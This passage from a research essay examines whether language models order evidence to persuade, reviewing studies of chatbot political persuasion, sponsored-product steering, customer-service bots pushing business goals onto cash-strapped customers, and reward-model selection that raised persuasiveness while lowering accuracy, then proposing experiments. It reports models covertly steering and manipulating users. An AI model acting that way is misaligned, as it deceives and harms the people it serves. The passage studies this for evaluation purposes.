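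This score measures how much a summary covers the source's opening, not the order in which the summary presents information. A summary that drew mainly on a review's opening praise would count as biased even if it put the complaints first. The score also does not show that position caused the difference, because Alessa and colleagues did not reorder the sources. If a reviewer starts with the main point, a good summary should resemble the beginning more than the middle.

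The score also counts only summaries that favour the beginning over the middle. Similarity measures are noisy, so some summaries would pass the threshold by chance, and a fair comparison would also count those that favoured the middle by the same margin. On average, the summaries were still slightly closer to the beginning than to the middle for every model and type of text, by between 0.001 and 0.022. But the models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini, all now old, so even this slight tilt may not apply to current chatbots.

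The same team's best-known result is about sentiment rather than order. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or language-model summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for review readers. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as making customers 32% more likely to buy.

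The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the sentiment, such as from negative to positive. The result shows that a summary with a different tone can change what people say they would buy. It can't show how much a typical summary would do so, or what effect reordering the same points would have.

### Where each source ends up in the answer

A direct test would compare the order in which a model receives its sources with the order in which it uses them. Researchers could run this test on answers that Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) collected for another purpose in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. For each of 301 questions, they gave GPT-4o and 34 hired writers the same 20 web passages and asked for answers of about 250 words that cited the passages used. The citations would show whether GPT-4o and the human writers tend to use passages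 in the order they are listed.

But a search system had ranked the passages by relevance, so a model that ignored their order and began with the most relevant material would still seem to follow it. To rule this out, researchers would have to shuffle the passages before giving them to the model.

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) controlled the order of the sources. Six models answered shopping questions using exactly two sources, with invented brand names so that the models couldn't rely on a product's reputation. When the sources differed only in position, the models almost always cited the first source first, with estimated odds above 1,700 to 1 in every model.

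A model with two equally good sources has to start with one of them, and starting at the top of the list does little harm. Relevance to the question also had a very large effect on which sources the models cited. About 86% of the answers in the whole experiment cited only one source, which is more worrying. If the models also took their information for those answers from only one source, the order of the list could determine which evidence the user saw at all.

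*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) also found that in answers from two Chinese services, DeepSeek and Tencent Yuanbao, sources cited earlier tended to appear in a larger share of the paragraphs. The correlation between a source's position and its coverage was about −0.30. This is partly because a source that first appears in the opening paragraph has more paragraphs left in which to appear again. Even so, a reader would often see the same source both first and most often, which would make it difficult to separate the effect of order from the effect of repetition.

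Vishwakarma and colleagues, who work at the software company Sprinklr, include in their paper a checklist for businesses that want chatbots to cite them. One of its recommendations is to improve their position in search results. If the manufacturer of the migraine tablet did this and its page rose above the regulator's notice, a chatbot might open with the benefits. The manufacturer would then be exploiting the order of evidence, and the model would only be passing that order on.

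## Do models arrange evidence to win readers over?

A chatbot that repeats the order of its search results isn't arranging evidence to suit an aim. To test whether a model does arrange evidence this way, researchers would have to keep the evidence the same, change the aim, and see whether the order changes. For example, they could give a model the six sentences about the migraine tablet in a shuffled order and require it to use all of them word for word. They would ask it to encourage the user to take the tablet in some runs and to discourage the user in others. If the benefits came first much more often in the encouraging answers, the order would depend on the aim. The model might still only be imitating the way people write advertisements and warnings, so the researchers would also need to test whether the order changes readers' beliefs.

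A limited search found no published experiment testing whether models arrange evidence to persuade readers, although one may exist. The nearest is *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which uses the position of arguments to infer a model's values. The researchers had models write answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments, and used GPT-4o to identify the values behind each one. They then divided each argument's position by the number of arguments in the answer, so the second of ten would score 0.2. Because they had asked the models to put the arguments for their preferred values first, the study can't show whether models would order arguments this way unprompted, or would do it to persuade anyone.

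Most of the other relevant experiments measured how much models' writing persuades people, or how much it favours a product or a political side. They studied models as writers, and often human readers too, but none recorded the order in which the models presented evidence.

### Chatbots that argue about politics

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. For the *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) gives the main results. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale,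 roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

Lin and colleagues also had two language models score the conversations for 27 persuasive strategies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and attempts to pre-empt objections were less persuasive. None of the 27 strategies concerns the order of evidence. The closest is "build rapport", which includes pointing out areas of agreement before turning to differences. Each strategy received a single score per conversation, so a chatbot that opened with its best evidence and one that saved it for the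 end could score the same.

The researchers also set part of the order themselves. In the main version of each election experiment, they instructed the chatbot to begin by acknowledging the other person's views. They left out a strategy called gradual persuasion, which changes opinions in small steps, because three rounds were too few for it.

Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts more directly by forbidding some of the chatbots to use them. In Canada, conversations with a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it couldn't. On the same measure, they found no significant difference for his rival Mark Carney or for either candidate in Poland. The instruction also banned counterevidence and reasoned argument, so the experiment compares a chatbot that can argue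 with one that hardly can. It provides little evidence about how a chatbot should arrange its arguments.

The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared persuasive tactics by randomly giving models one of eight instructions. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Two well-known psychological tactics did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic style of conversation that campaigners developed for talking to voters on their doorsteps. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the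 variation in how persuasive it was.

Models may now be better at arranging evidence to persuade readers than people who do it professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Debaters practise ordering their arguments, but a comparison of overall persuasiveness can't show whether the AI won because of how it ordered its arguments, its command of facts or something else.

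### What the finding about facts implies for order

If a model gains most by adding evidence, rearranging the evidence it already has is probably not the main source of its influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that tailoring arguments to each person added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, even when the model knew the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A writer often needs to know a lot about a reader to choose an order that works on them (section 3), and these results give some reason to doubt that models can turn such knowledge into influence.

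However, none of these experiments varied the order of the evidence. The 44% figure describes differences between conditions, so it can't measure the effect of anything the conditions shared. If every model opened with its best evidence regardless of its instructions, order could have made every conversation more persuasive without explaining any of the differences. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims separately from everything else. A message with more facts is usually longer and may also have a different structure.

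The chatbots were also arguing for one side. A chatbot instructed to win votes will mostly give reasons to vote for its candidate, and the belief-adjustment model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. The persuasion experiments are therefore poorly suited to detecting order effects that might arise from mixed evidence, such as a list of benefits and risks.

The order of evidence could have a larger effect when a chatbot presents more facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. If Hogarth and Einhorn were right that early items dominate in a long series, a fact-heavy chatbot's first claims would matter more than its last.

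Placement may have as large an effect as adding facts. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, moving a summary to the top of a search page changed attitudes by 3% to 5% of the scale's range, while the instruction to use facts increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. However, the two figures come from different people, topics and kinds of text, and moving a whole one-sided summary, as Xu and colleagues did, probably has more effect than moving a sentence within an answer.

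Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. People may hold a weak opening against an advocate but not against a source that seems neutral (section 2), so the order that worked best in these experiments might not work best for an assistant that people trust.

### Sponsored books

Shopping gives a chatbot more to arrange, because it has to describe several products and show one of them first. Section 4 used Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books to estimate the effect of position. The same experiment also shows what models do when someone instructs them to favour a product. It involved 2,012 people and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and had five conditions:

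| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

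The detection score is the proportion of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself (4.4 points, 95% confidence interval −3.9 to 12.7), but telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. Labelling the sponsored books reduced their share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Even with the labels, most people could not say which books the chatbot had been promoting.

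To find out how the models persuaded users, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven strategies, six for making a book more attractive and five for making its rivals less so. In the main persuasion condition, models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also connected sponsored books to the user's stated tastes much more often, and wrote about 67 more words about them. Adding caveats to the rival books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms were the strategies most closely associated with users choosing sponsored books. The models chose when to use each strategy, so these associations don't prove that the strategies caused the users' choices.

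None of the eleven codes records placement. The researchers fixed the position of the sponsored books, so they could not observe whether a model would move a favoured book to the front. They also coded each description separately, based on what it contained. A model might call one novel "slow to start, but gripping" and another "gripping, but slow to start" (both phrases are invented). These descriptions contain the same praise and caveat, so they would probably receive the same codes, although only the first ends on the praise.

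One part of the analysis suggests that order within the descriptions may not have mattered much. Hiding the persuasion made it 20.5 points less effective. This gap shrank to 8.8 points after adjusting for the eleven strategies, and to 1.7 after also adjusting for features such as length and emotional tone. That leaves little for unmeasured factors such as order to explain. But order may have changed along with length or the use of caveats, in which case the adjustment would have removed its effect too. The analysis also covers only the chatbots instructed to persuade. It doesn't explain the 34-point gap between them and the neutral chatbot, where a deliberate change in the order of praise and criticism would be most likely to show up.

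### Tests of political balance

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't ask it to persuade them, so tests of ordinary answers are closer to everyday use. In a widely discussed test published in June 2026, the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%.

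OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The 30-word limit is a problem because it leaves little room for two sides of an argument. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to add context. Without the limit, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give one-sided answers much less often.

Another weakness of counting sides is that an answer can mention both and still recommend one. A stricter test would score an answer's overall lean by how much evidence it gives each side, where it hedges and what it concludes. By that standard, OpenAI's model still leans left in most answers, usually mildly, and Anthropic's is usually even-handed.

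The first method measures which arguments appear, and the second measures which side the answer leans toward, but neither measures the order of the arguments. Suppose a model sets out the case for electing the US president by popular vote and then the case for keeping the Electoral College. The Post's method would mark the answer as containing both sides, whichever case came first. A judge of overall lean might treat the last argument as the conclusion, but the score would not separate that effect from the effects of everything else in the answer.

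Gemini's answers did best on the Post's measure, but they also leave the most room for order to influence readers. More than nine in ten of them presented both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position, so one had to come first, whereas a one-sided answer has no opposing case to put second. Anyone with the answers could count how often each side came first. If the left-leaning side nearly always did, the order would be systematic, but the wording of the questions might be the cause, because a model may just follow the order in which the user names the options.

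### Could training reward a persuasive order?

A model could also learn a persuasive order without anyone asking for one, through what section 1 called rewarded ordering. This would happen if four things were true:

1. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers.
2. Raters give higher scores to answers that convince them.
3. The order of the points affects how convincing an answer is.
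4. Training detects this preference and carries it over into everyday answers.

Schaul notes that AI companies hire workers to rate which responses are better and use the ratings to refine their models.

It is much less clear whether raters reward answers for convincing them. None of the experiments described here tested this, though research on approval training itself may have. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the academic study on which the Post based its test, 10,000 Americans judged chatbots' political answers and preferred neutral ones, even to answers that matched their own party's views. This suggests that approval doesn't reward obvious slant. But shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, even when the chatbot was secretly steering them. Steering may not have increased their satisfaction, since the neutral chatbot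 also scored higher than the search page, but it evidently didn't spoil it.

People's dislike of obvious slant could push models towards persuading through order instead. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. If raters mark down one-sided answers, training will favour answers that cover both sides, where order can still tilt the reader. People also seem to be bad at noticing placement, judging by the low detection score when the chatbot only put sponsored books first. The suggested effect of training is conjecture, and nobody appears to have tested it.

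The evidence from human readers in sections 2 to 4 suggests that order affects how convincing an answer is, but not that the same order is always more convincing. This matters for training because if benefits-first answers convinced half of raters and put off the other half, their ratings would cancel out and the model wouldn't learn to favor either order. By the predictions in section 4, the better order for a single answer can also be the worse one for a conversation, so a model trained on ratings of single answers could learn an order that makes its conclusion less convincing in a long exchange. Using language models as raters would add another distortion, since the models in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) overwhelmingly preferred whichever of two messages came second.

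*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the best evidence that training could detect a persuasive order. The study used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to predict how far each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open models from Meta's Llama family, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive, on top of an average effect of 7.3 points. The chosen replies also contained more checkable claims, and a smaller share of their claims were accurate, although nobody had designed the system to select for either feature.

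The extra claims don't seem to explain most of the gain. The selected replies added 1.15 claims per conversation. In the comparison of the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, or 15%. The rate may differ for replies picked by a reward model, but something else about those replies was probably also persuasive. It could have been their wording, how well they answered the person's objections, or the order of their claims, which the researchers did not measure.

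This kind of selection can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent pattern in the system's answers. Suppose raters preferred the benefits-first answer about the tablet in 52% of comparisons with an otherwise identical risks-first answer. A developer would need about 4,900 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual significance level. But if a reward model learned the preference, and 12 drafts were otherwise equally good, the system would send a benefits-first draft whenever there was one. If half of all drafts put the benefits first, only 1 in 4,096 sets of 12 would have no such draft.

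Using a reward model to choose among drafts only works if the drafts differ. The same method gained just 0.6 points on average with commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. A model that always lists benefits before risks would give it no alternative order to select. Training, unlike choosing among finished drafts, changes the model itself. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, they found no statistically detectable increase in persuasiveness.

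Developers' ordinary training can change how persuasive a model is, whether or not they intend it. The researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether approval ratings caused the change or whether anyone at the company wanted it. The newer version also made many more claims when instructed to give facts, which may explain much of its advantage. Comparing where the two versions placed their strongest evidence would show whether the order of evidence had changed too.

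## How could exploitation of order be measured?

Section 1 split the idea that models exploit order into three claims: the order in which models present evidence is systematic, it depends on a conclusion, and it changes what readers believe. No published method appears to test all three together, so the test described here is an illustration, with one stage for each claim and some parts taken from studies of related problems. Stages 1 and 2 test models as writers, and stage 3 tests human readers.

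### Scoring the order of an answer

Stage 1 turns each answer into a number. Researchers first split the answer into items that each make one point. For example, "It prevents two migraines a month but makes some people drowsy" contains two items. Software can do part of this work. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, used software to sort sentences into claims, premises, major claims and other material with an accuracy of 0.77. At that rate, nearly one sentence in four is mislabeled, so people would have to check the results.

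Coders then mark whether each item supports or opposes a fixed claim, such as "this user should take the tablet", and how strongly. A coder who has just read three benefits may underrate the risk that follows, so coders should see the items one at a time, in shuffled order, without knowing which conclusion the model was arguing for. The same precautions are needed when the coders are language models, because the judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* often changed their verdicts when two texts swapped places.

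Raters will probably agree more about which way an ordering pushes the reader than about how strongly it pushes. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 300 replies from customer-service chatbots. Their agreement on whether a reply pushed the customer towards a particular option had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was lower, at 0.69, for whether the reply used the customer's own disclosures to persuade them. Rating strength also takes some interpretation, so those ratings are likely to be noisier than ratings of direction.

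Each item's position runs from 0 for the first item to 1 for the last. In an answer with $n$ items, item $i$ has position $(i-1)/(n-1)$. The early-placement score is then

$$E = \text{mean position of opposing items} - \text{mean position of supporting items}$$

A positive score means that the supporting evidence comes earlier on average. In the benefits-first answer about the migraine tablet, the benefits are at positions 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and the risks are at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The mean positions are 0.2 and 0.8, so the score is 0.6. The risks-first answer scores −0.6. An answer that alternates, starting with a benefit, scores 0.2 because each benefit comes just before a risk.

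The highest possible score is $n/(2(n-1))$, which is 1 for two items, 0.6 for six and about 0.53 for twenty. Dividing by this maximum makes answers of different lengths comparable. Across all pairs of one supporting and one opposing item, the result is the share in which the supporting item comes first minus the share in which the opposing item does. In the alternating answer, the benefit comes first in six of the nine pairs, so the result is 6/9 − 3/9, or a third.

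One answer can't show that a model orders evidence systematically. A model that shuffled three benefits and three risks at random would put all the benefits first in one answer out of 20 on average, and its scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.31. The average score over 100 such answers would fall within 0.06 of zero about 95% of the time, so an average of 0.3 would be very hard to attribute to chance. The answers should cover many questions, because 100 answers about one tablet might only show how models write about that tablet.

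The score misses some patterns. An answer that runs benefit, risk, risk, benefit scores 0, yet Russo and his co-authors used a similar arrangement to get people to choose the worse restaurant. Researchers should therefore also record which side gets the first item and which gets the last. The score also doesn't account for how strong each item is. Suppose the tablet's main benefit is three times as strong as each of the other two, and the risks are equally strong as one another. If researchers weight positions by strength, the benefits-first answer scores 0.68 when the main benefit comes first and 0.52 when it comes third. Without weighting, it scores 0.6 in both cases.

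The published measures most similar to this score assess whether each viewpoint gets a fair place in a list of search results. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) tested several of them on artificial rankings with known amounts of bias. All of them could distinguish levels of bias, but which one was most sensitive depended on the number of viewpoints, the mix of items and the severity of the bias. The early-placement score would need a similar test on artificial answers before anyone relied on it.

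### Reversing the model's goal

A model may score high in stage 1 just because it habitually lists benefits before risks. Stage 2 therefore uses the test from section 6, which gives the model the same six sentences about the tablet with opposite goals. A model that always puts benefits first scores 0.6 under both goals, a difference of zero. A model whose order depends entirely on its goal scores 0.6 and −0.6, a difference of 1.2. If scores vary as much as they would under random shuffling, about 150 answers per goal would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

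Jiang and colleagues used goal reversal to study whether models push an option, although they didn't measure order. They first asked each model to choose between two options 20 times with no goal, and kept the cases in which it clearly preferred one. They then made promoting the other option the goal of the business running the chatbot. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. Across nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the assigned option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one.

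A test of order should include the same kind of run without a goal, to show which instruction goes against the model's usual verdict. It should also check that the model adopted the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the assigned option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the wording of the instruction. If such a model kept the same order under both goals, this would show only that it had ignored the instruction.

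Several other influences on order could look like an effect of the goal:

- **Strength.** When models choose their own evidence, an encouraging answer may contain stronger benefits, which a good writer might put first anyway. Fixed sentences prevent this. In freely written answers, researchers could compare only benefits and risks with similar strength ratings.
- **Relevance.** A user who drives for a living should hear about drowsiness early. The user's message should therefore be identical under both goals.
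- **Question wording.** A model asked "Should I take it or avoid it?" may discuss taking it first because the user mentioned that first. *MillStone* (2025), a test of whether arguments change models' positions on contentious issues, used neutrally paraphrased questions and included a condition with equal numbers of arguments on each side. A test of order could do both, and name the two options in each order equally often.
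- **Source order.** The model may simply copy the sequence it received. Researchers should shuffle the six sentences before each run and use every shuffled list once under each goal, so that copying affects both goals equally.

Averages can also hide differences between users. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models booked flights for users under instructions to favour certain airlines. The researchers varied the user's apparent wealth and repeated the test with two rewordings of the instruction. They also chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's bias towards a brand couldn't explain the results. Gemini 3 Pro recommended a sponsored flight costing nearly twice as much as the alternative to 74% of privileged users and 27% of disadvantaged ones. Similarly, if a model put benefits first for one group and last for another, its average score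 could be close to zero even though it was changing the order to suit each group.

Goal reversal tests whether order follows an assigned conclusion. It is harder to test whether order follows a conclusion the model favours without instructions. Researchers could ask for the model's verdict in a separate conversation and see whether it predicts the order of an ordinary answer. Even if it does, whatever made the model favour the tablet might also have made the benefits more relevant to the question. Asking for the verdict at the end of the same answer would be worse, because models write in sequence, and an answer that happened to open with the benefits might lead the model to a favourable verdict.

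### Telling the model how people will read

Even if a model orders evidence very differently under different goals, it might only be imitating advertisements and warnings. A better test would change what the model is told about its readers.

By the belief-adjustment model, a writer who wants to encourage people to take the tablet should put the benefits first for people who judge once at the end, and last for people who judge after each sentence. Researchers could tell a model which kind of reader to expect and compare its scores. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

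| Model's goal | Readers judge once at the end | Readers judge after each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Discourage | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The top row changes by 0.6 in the direction the theory predicts, and the bottom row changes by 0.6 in the opposite direction. Subtracting one change from the other gives an adaptation of 1.2. A model might instead put the risks first for every step-by-step reader, perhaps so that someone who stops early at least sees the safety information. That would lower both rows by the same amount, giving an adaptation of zero.

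Jiang and colleagues used the same calculation, a difference-in-differences, to test whether models target vulnerable customers. They changed one sentence in the customer's message, for example from "Money is not an issue for me right now" to "Money is extremely tight for me right now". They then measured how much a business goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation to persuade them. In the nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't. It was 3.4 points smaller for customers who admitted to knowing little than for those who said they were well informed. Changing one sentence about the customer therefore changed how these models persuaded, but no one has tested whether it would also change the order in which they present evidence.

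Telling a model about response mode might reveal that the experiment is about order. Describing the display would be less obvious. One group of prompts could mention an app that shows one sentence at a time with a rating slider below it, and the other a printed page with one question at the bottom. As a check, some prompts could mention an irrelevant detail, such as text colour, which shouldn't affect how the model orders the evidence.

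A language model might also predict reader behavior that differs from what the belief-adjustment model predicts. Miller and colleagues found primacy in students who judged after every fact, so a language model that predicted the same would have no reason to save its best evidence for last with such readers. Researchers could ask the language model in a separate conversation which order would persuade each kind of reader, then check whether it uses that order. If it consistently does, and reverses the order when its goal reverses, imitation becomes a much less plausible explanation.

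Reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer, could add to this evidence. A trace that contained a plan to put the pregnancy warning in the middle, where the user would be least likely to dwell on it, would be strong evidence of deliberate ordering. A trace that never mentioned order would be weak evidence against it, because the trace may leave out some of what shaped the answer. Training could also have made a persuasive order so habitual that the model doesn't need to reason about it. With open models, researchers could delete a remark about order from the trace, let the model continue from the edited version, and see whether the order changes.

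Researchers should also run the test with reasoning switched off, since reasoning can change the behaviour they want to measure. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking was the only model that never recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users.

### Showing people both orders

Stage 3 tests whether the order changes what people believe. Researchers randomly assign each person to read either the model's original answer or a reordered version with the same content, then ask how likely they would be to take the tablet. The most informative comparison would use orders the model produced under opposite goals, because it would measure the effect of orders the model actually produces. Comparing all benefits first with all risks first would test a contrast that the model may never produce.

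The main outcome should be people's judgment after they read the whole answer, because it is hard to infer a final order effect from the shift after each source (Section 4). Researchers should also ask people to make a decision, since order can change how likely people think something is without changing what they do about it.

The six sentences about the tablet can go in any order, but most real answers can't be shuffled like that. A paragraph that begins "Despite this risk" makes no sense before the risk has been mentioned. If researchers only moved the paragraphs, readers might think less of the tablet because the answer was confusing. Rewriting the transitions would solve that problem, but the versions would then differ in wording as well as order.

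*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time in stories, dealt with a similar problem. To test the effect of removing certain cue words, the researchers had a model rewrite each story twice, once without the cues and once as an ordinary paraphrase. Comparing the two versions separated the effect of the cues from the effect of rewording. For a test of order, a model could write one paraphrase that keeps the original order and another that changes it. Any difference between readers of the two paraphrases would be due to order, provided the wording was otherwise equivalent. A third group could read the unedited answer, to show whether paraphrasing itself has an effect.

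People would still have to check the paraphrases. In the study of time illusions, one researcher checked the rewritten pairs by hand and found that 95% kept the original events and order. *CLEAR* warns that models tend to write in a more positive tone, which can change the meaning of an argument they rewrite. The coders from stage 1 could rate the items in both paraphrases, without knowing which was which, to confirm that the evidence was equally strong.

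Removing transitions also has a drawback, because they are part of how writers use order. "It is unsafe in pregnancy, but it prevents two migraines a month" puts more emphasis on the benefit than two separate sentences would. An experiment with standalone sentences isolates the effect of order, but it may underestimate how much a model's natural arrangement of evidence can shift beliefs.

### How many readers the experiment needs

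Order effects within a single answer may be small, and small effects require many people. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule that is easy to remember. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about $16s^2/d^2$ people, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $d$ is the difference. The 16 is a rounded value of $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If we measure the difference in standard deviations, the rule becomes

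$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2} \text{ per group}$$

| Difference in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.17 | about 550 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

The experiments in section 4 help show which row is realistic. In Xu and colleagues' search-page experiment, placement explained about 0.4% of the remaining variation in attitudes. For two equal groups, that is a difference of roughly 0.13 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 1,000 people per group. Reordering a single answer probably has a smaller effect, so 1,600 per group is a reasonable target. Wang and colleagues planned their study of Amazon summaries, which had 278 participants, to detect a medium-sized effect. If each participant had given only one final rating, two groups of 139 would have been enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations or more.

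The same rule applies to choices. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in how many chose a sponsored book. They observed a difference of 4.4 points between the search page and the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, and would have needed about 1,500 people per group to detect a difference that small. For an effect as large as the 27-point swing that Miller and colleagues found among students, 55 per group would be enough.

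Adding readers doesn't help if the experiment uses too few answers. Suppose reordering shifts judgments by 0.1 standard deviations on average, but the effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2. With only four answers, the average effect would have a standard error of at least 0.1, however many people took part. With 100 answers, that source of error would fall to 0.02. The debate experiment in section 4 had this weakness, since its 369 readers saw only four stories in total. Having each person read several answers on different topics, some in the original order and some reordered, would reduce the number of people needed.

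Researchers should also vary whether people judge the evidence step by step or only at the end, because the belief-adjustment model predicts opposite order effects for these two response modes. If reordering shifted judgments by 0.1 in opposite directions in the two modes, detecting the contrast would take about 3,200 people (800 in each of four groups), the same total as a simple comparison of two orders. If only one mode showed the effect, the total would rise to 12,800.

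These numbers are large but affordable. Wang and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for about ten minutes, and paying 3,200 people at that rate would cost $8,000 before recruitment fees.

### Simulated readers are poor substitutes

Simulating the readers with language models would be even cheaper. Researchers already simulate online debates this way, but recent comparisons suggest that models are poor at predicting which arguments change people's minds.

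Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change it. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the original poster's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but its agreement with people was still slight (a kappa of 0.178). Some of the disagreement may arise because each label records one person's reaction, and another reader might have reacted differently. But the models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several models wouldn't remove the error.

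In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 participants in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant from a profile of their demographics, personality and initial opinion. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias towards either side, but their predictions missed participants' final opinions by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and were poor at ranking the comments by how convincing people found them. Their predictions failed altogether without the participants' real initial opinions.

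A model can estimate people's average opinion correctly and still misestimate the effect of order. An error that was the same for both orders would cancel when researchers compared them, but an error that depended on order would not. Researchers have good reason to expect such errors, because Cekinmez and colleagues found that many models have position biases opposite to people's.

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's experiment with flattering and unflattering adjectives for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using 200 pairs of job candidates. When the models rated the candidates separately, ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both the same rating. When the ratings differed, both models clearly preferred the candidate whose negative adjectives came first, the opposite of what Asch found in people. When ChatGPT saw both candidates in one prompt, it preferred the one whose positive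 adjectives came first. The models are now old, but ChatGPT's reversal shows that the direction of a simulated order effect can depend on how researchers set up the simulation.

Simulations can get the direction of an effect right but misjudge its size. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, the models erred in the same direction as people wherever people showed an illusion about time. But the models chose the answer that fitted the illusion 17 percentage points more often, so a researcher who relied on them would have overestimated the effect. Models may also have learned about famous experiments such as Asch's from their training text, so they could reproduce a published result without reacting to the evidence as a reader would.

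Models could still help prepare an experiment, for example by finding confusing transitions in a reordered answer, but the claim that an order changes what people believe has to be tested on people.

### What would count against exploitation

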